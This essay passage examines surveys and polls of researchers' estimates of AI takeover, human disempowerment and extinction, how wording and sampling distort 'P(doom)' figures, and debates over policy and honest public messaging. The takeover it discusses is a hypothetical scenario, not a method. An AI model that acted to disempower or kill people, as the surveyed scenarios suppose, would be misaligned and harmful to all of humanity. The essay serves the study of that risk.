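Katja Grace, who doubts that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous, has led four large surveys of AI researchers. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on their method, she says people underrate the surveys' credibility because of misunderstandings.

In the 2023 survey, published in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 1,321 of the 2,778 participants estimated how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. Headlines reported this as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, although the question also covered disempowerment.

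AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after people invited by mistake were removed. On the same general question, the median had risen to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents put the risk at 25 percent or more. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

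These surveys can't show what researchers think would happen after a takeover. Suppose two researchers both see a 20 percent chance of a takeover, but one thinks a takeover would have a 25 percent chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 90 percent. Their estimates of the chance of extinction would be 5 and 18 percent, but both would answer 20 percent to the AI Impacts question.

The December 2025 *Quick polls on AGI doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum separated two of these outcomes. Given artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks, the median estimates were a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 15 percent chance of disempowerment without one. But the first question had only 12 answers, and some of the later ones had between five and seven. "Catastrophe" could mean the death of 10 percent of humanity,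 so even these polls don't isolate extinction.

The polls are more useful as evidence of how differently people use the word "doom". Respondents chose the mildest outcome they would call doom from a list that ran from mass suffering, through a thousand people living forever in a space station, to greater inequality in a richer world. Of the 21 answers, about 80 percent didn't count disempowerment as doom. One participant gave disempowerment a 60 percent probability, far above their figure for catastrophe, so their probability of doom depended almost entirely on the definition.

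### Why these are judgements

There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate how often people survive, so even a consistent, well-informed forecaster has no way to check their estimate.

The wording of a question can by itself change the answer a great deal. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. AI Impacts couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap.

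Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question about extinction or disempowerment for a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and got a mean of 50.5 percent before the event started. A reader of the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* made a similar point about its sample, arguing that people who worry about present-day AI but doubt that AGI is near seldom go to a summit on existential security.

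Irving's estimate comes from a series of interviews that has the same problem. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the nonprofit Palisade Research found its interviewees through its own contacts, and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, another interviewee, put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high.

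Agreement between estimates isn't much reason to trust them either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports asking 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. They gave about the same answer as the researchers' latest median, but the paper warns that they were probably echoing published polls and other training data. Estimates from people who read the same forums and quote each other's numbers may also be less independent than they seem.

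One reader of Greenblatt's notes never knew how seriously to take any of his percentages and wondered when it would be better to say that we don't know enough to give a number. But the percentages are useful mainly because they show that Greenblatt and his critics disagree most about trade and kindness. Saying only that extinction was "quite possible" would have hidden that disagreement.

### Whether the difference matters for policy

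Greenblatt thinks the chance that a takeover causes extinction shouldn't usually change what people do. Whether that chance is 10 or 90 percent, a takeover would still disempower humanity and probably make the future much less good. Christiano says that a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of billions of deaths is unacceptably high, and that he cares about building a flourishing civilisation as well as about survival.

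This is convincing to anyone who thinks disempowerment is nearly as bad as death, but some people don't. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum polls would accept developing AGI at up to an 80 percent chance of "doom", because most of that was mild disempowerment in which machines might still end poverty and disease. A critic objected that the question asks, in effect, how many people one is willing to kill in expectation. Even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction would mean about 800,000 expected deaths. The two are talking about different outcomes, and they can't settle whether an 80 percent chance of doom is acceptable until they specify how much of it is the chance that people die.

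For people who care mainly about extinction, the difference matters only within a limited range of takeover probabilities. The median respondent in those polls thought a 1 percent chance of doom was enough to make developing AGI unacceptable. If a takeover leads to extinction 25 percent of the time, someone who applies that limit to extinction alone should oppose developing AGI once the chance of a takeover reaches 4 percent. If it does so 90 percent of the time, they should oppose it at about 1.1 percent. Someone with the same limit who thinks a takeover is 10 percent likely would oppose it either way.

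### Whether it matters for honesty

A commenter on Soares's post gave another reason the question matters. Most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so someone who cares mostly about the galaxies might find it convenient to tell them that everyone will die. If that claim is false, or if nobody has checked it carefully because it is persuasive, it misleads people, just as a climate activist would mislead them by saying that missing an emissions target will soon kill every human.

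Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since his post was only about a completely indifferent AI. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity will die if he means that humanity will be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely. As for the possibility that aliens revive humans, he pointed out that people who believe in an afterlife still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

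The afterlife comparison is a fair defence if an AI kills people and somebody later restores them from a recording. It doesn't cover an AI that leaves people alive, where his defence depends on his judgement that this is improbable. A sincere forecast isn't deceptive, even if it turns out to be wrong. But "everyone will die" sounds like a consensus among specialists, and those who expect a takeover disagree about it. One reader of the discussion had thought people expected extinction in more than 90 percent of outcomes from an unaligned AGI. After seeing the replies, the reader no longer knew whether "P(doom)" meant the chance of an unaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general.
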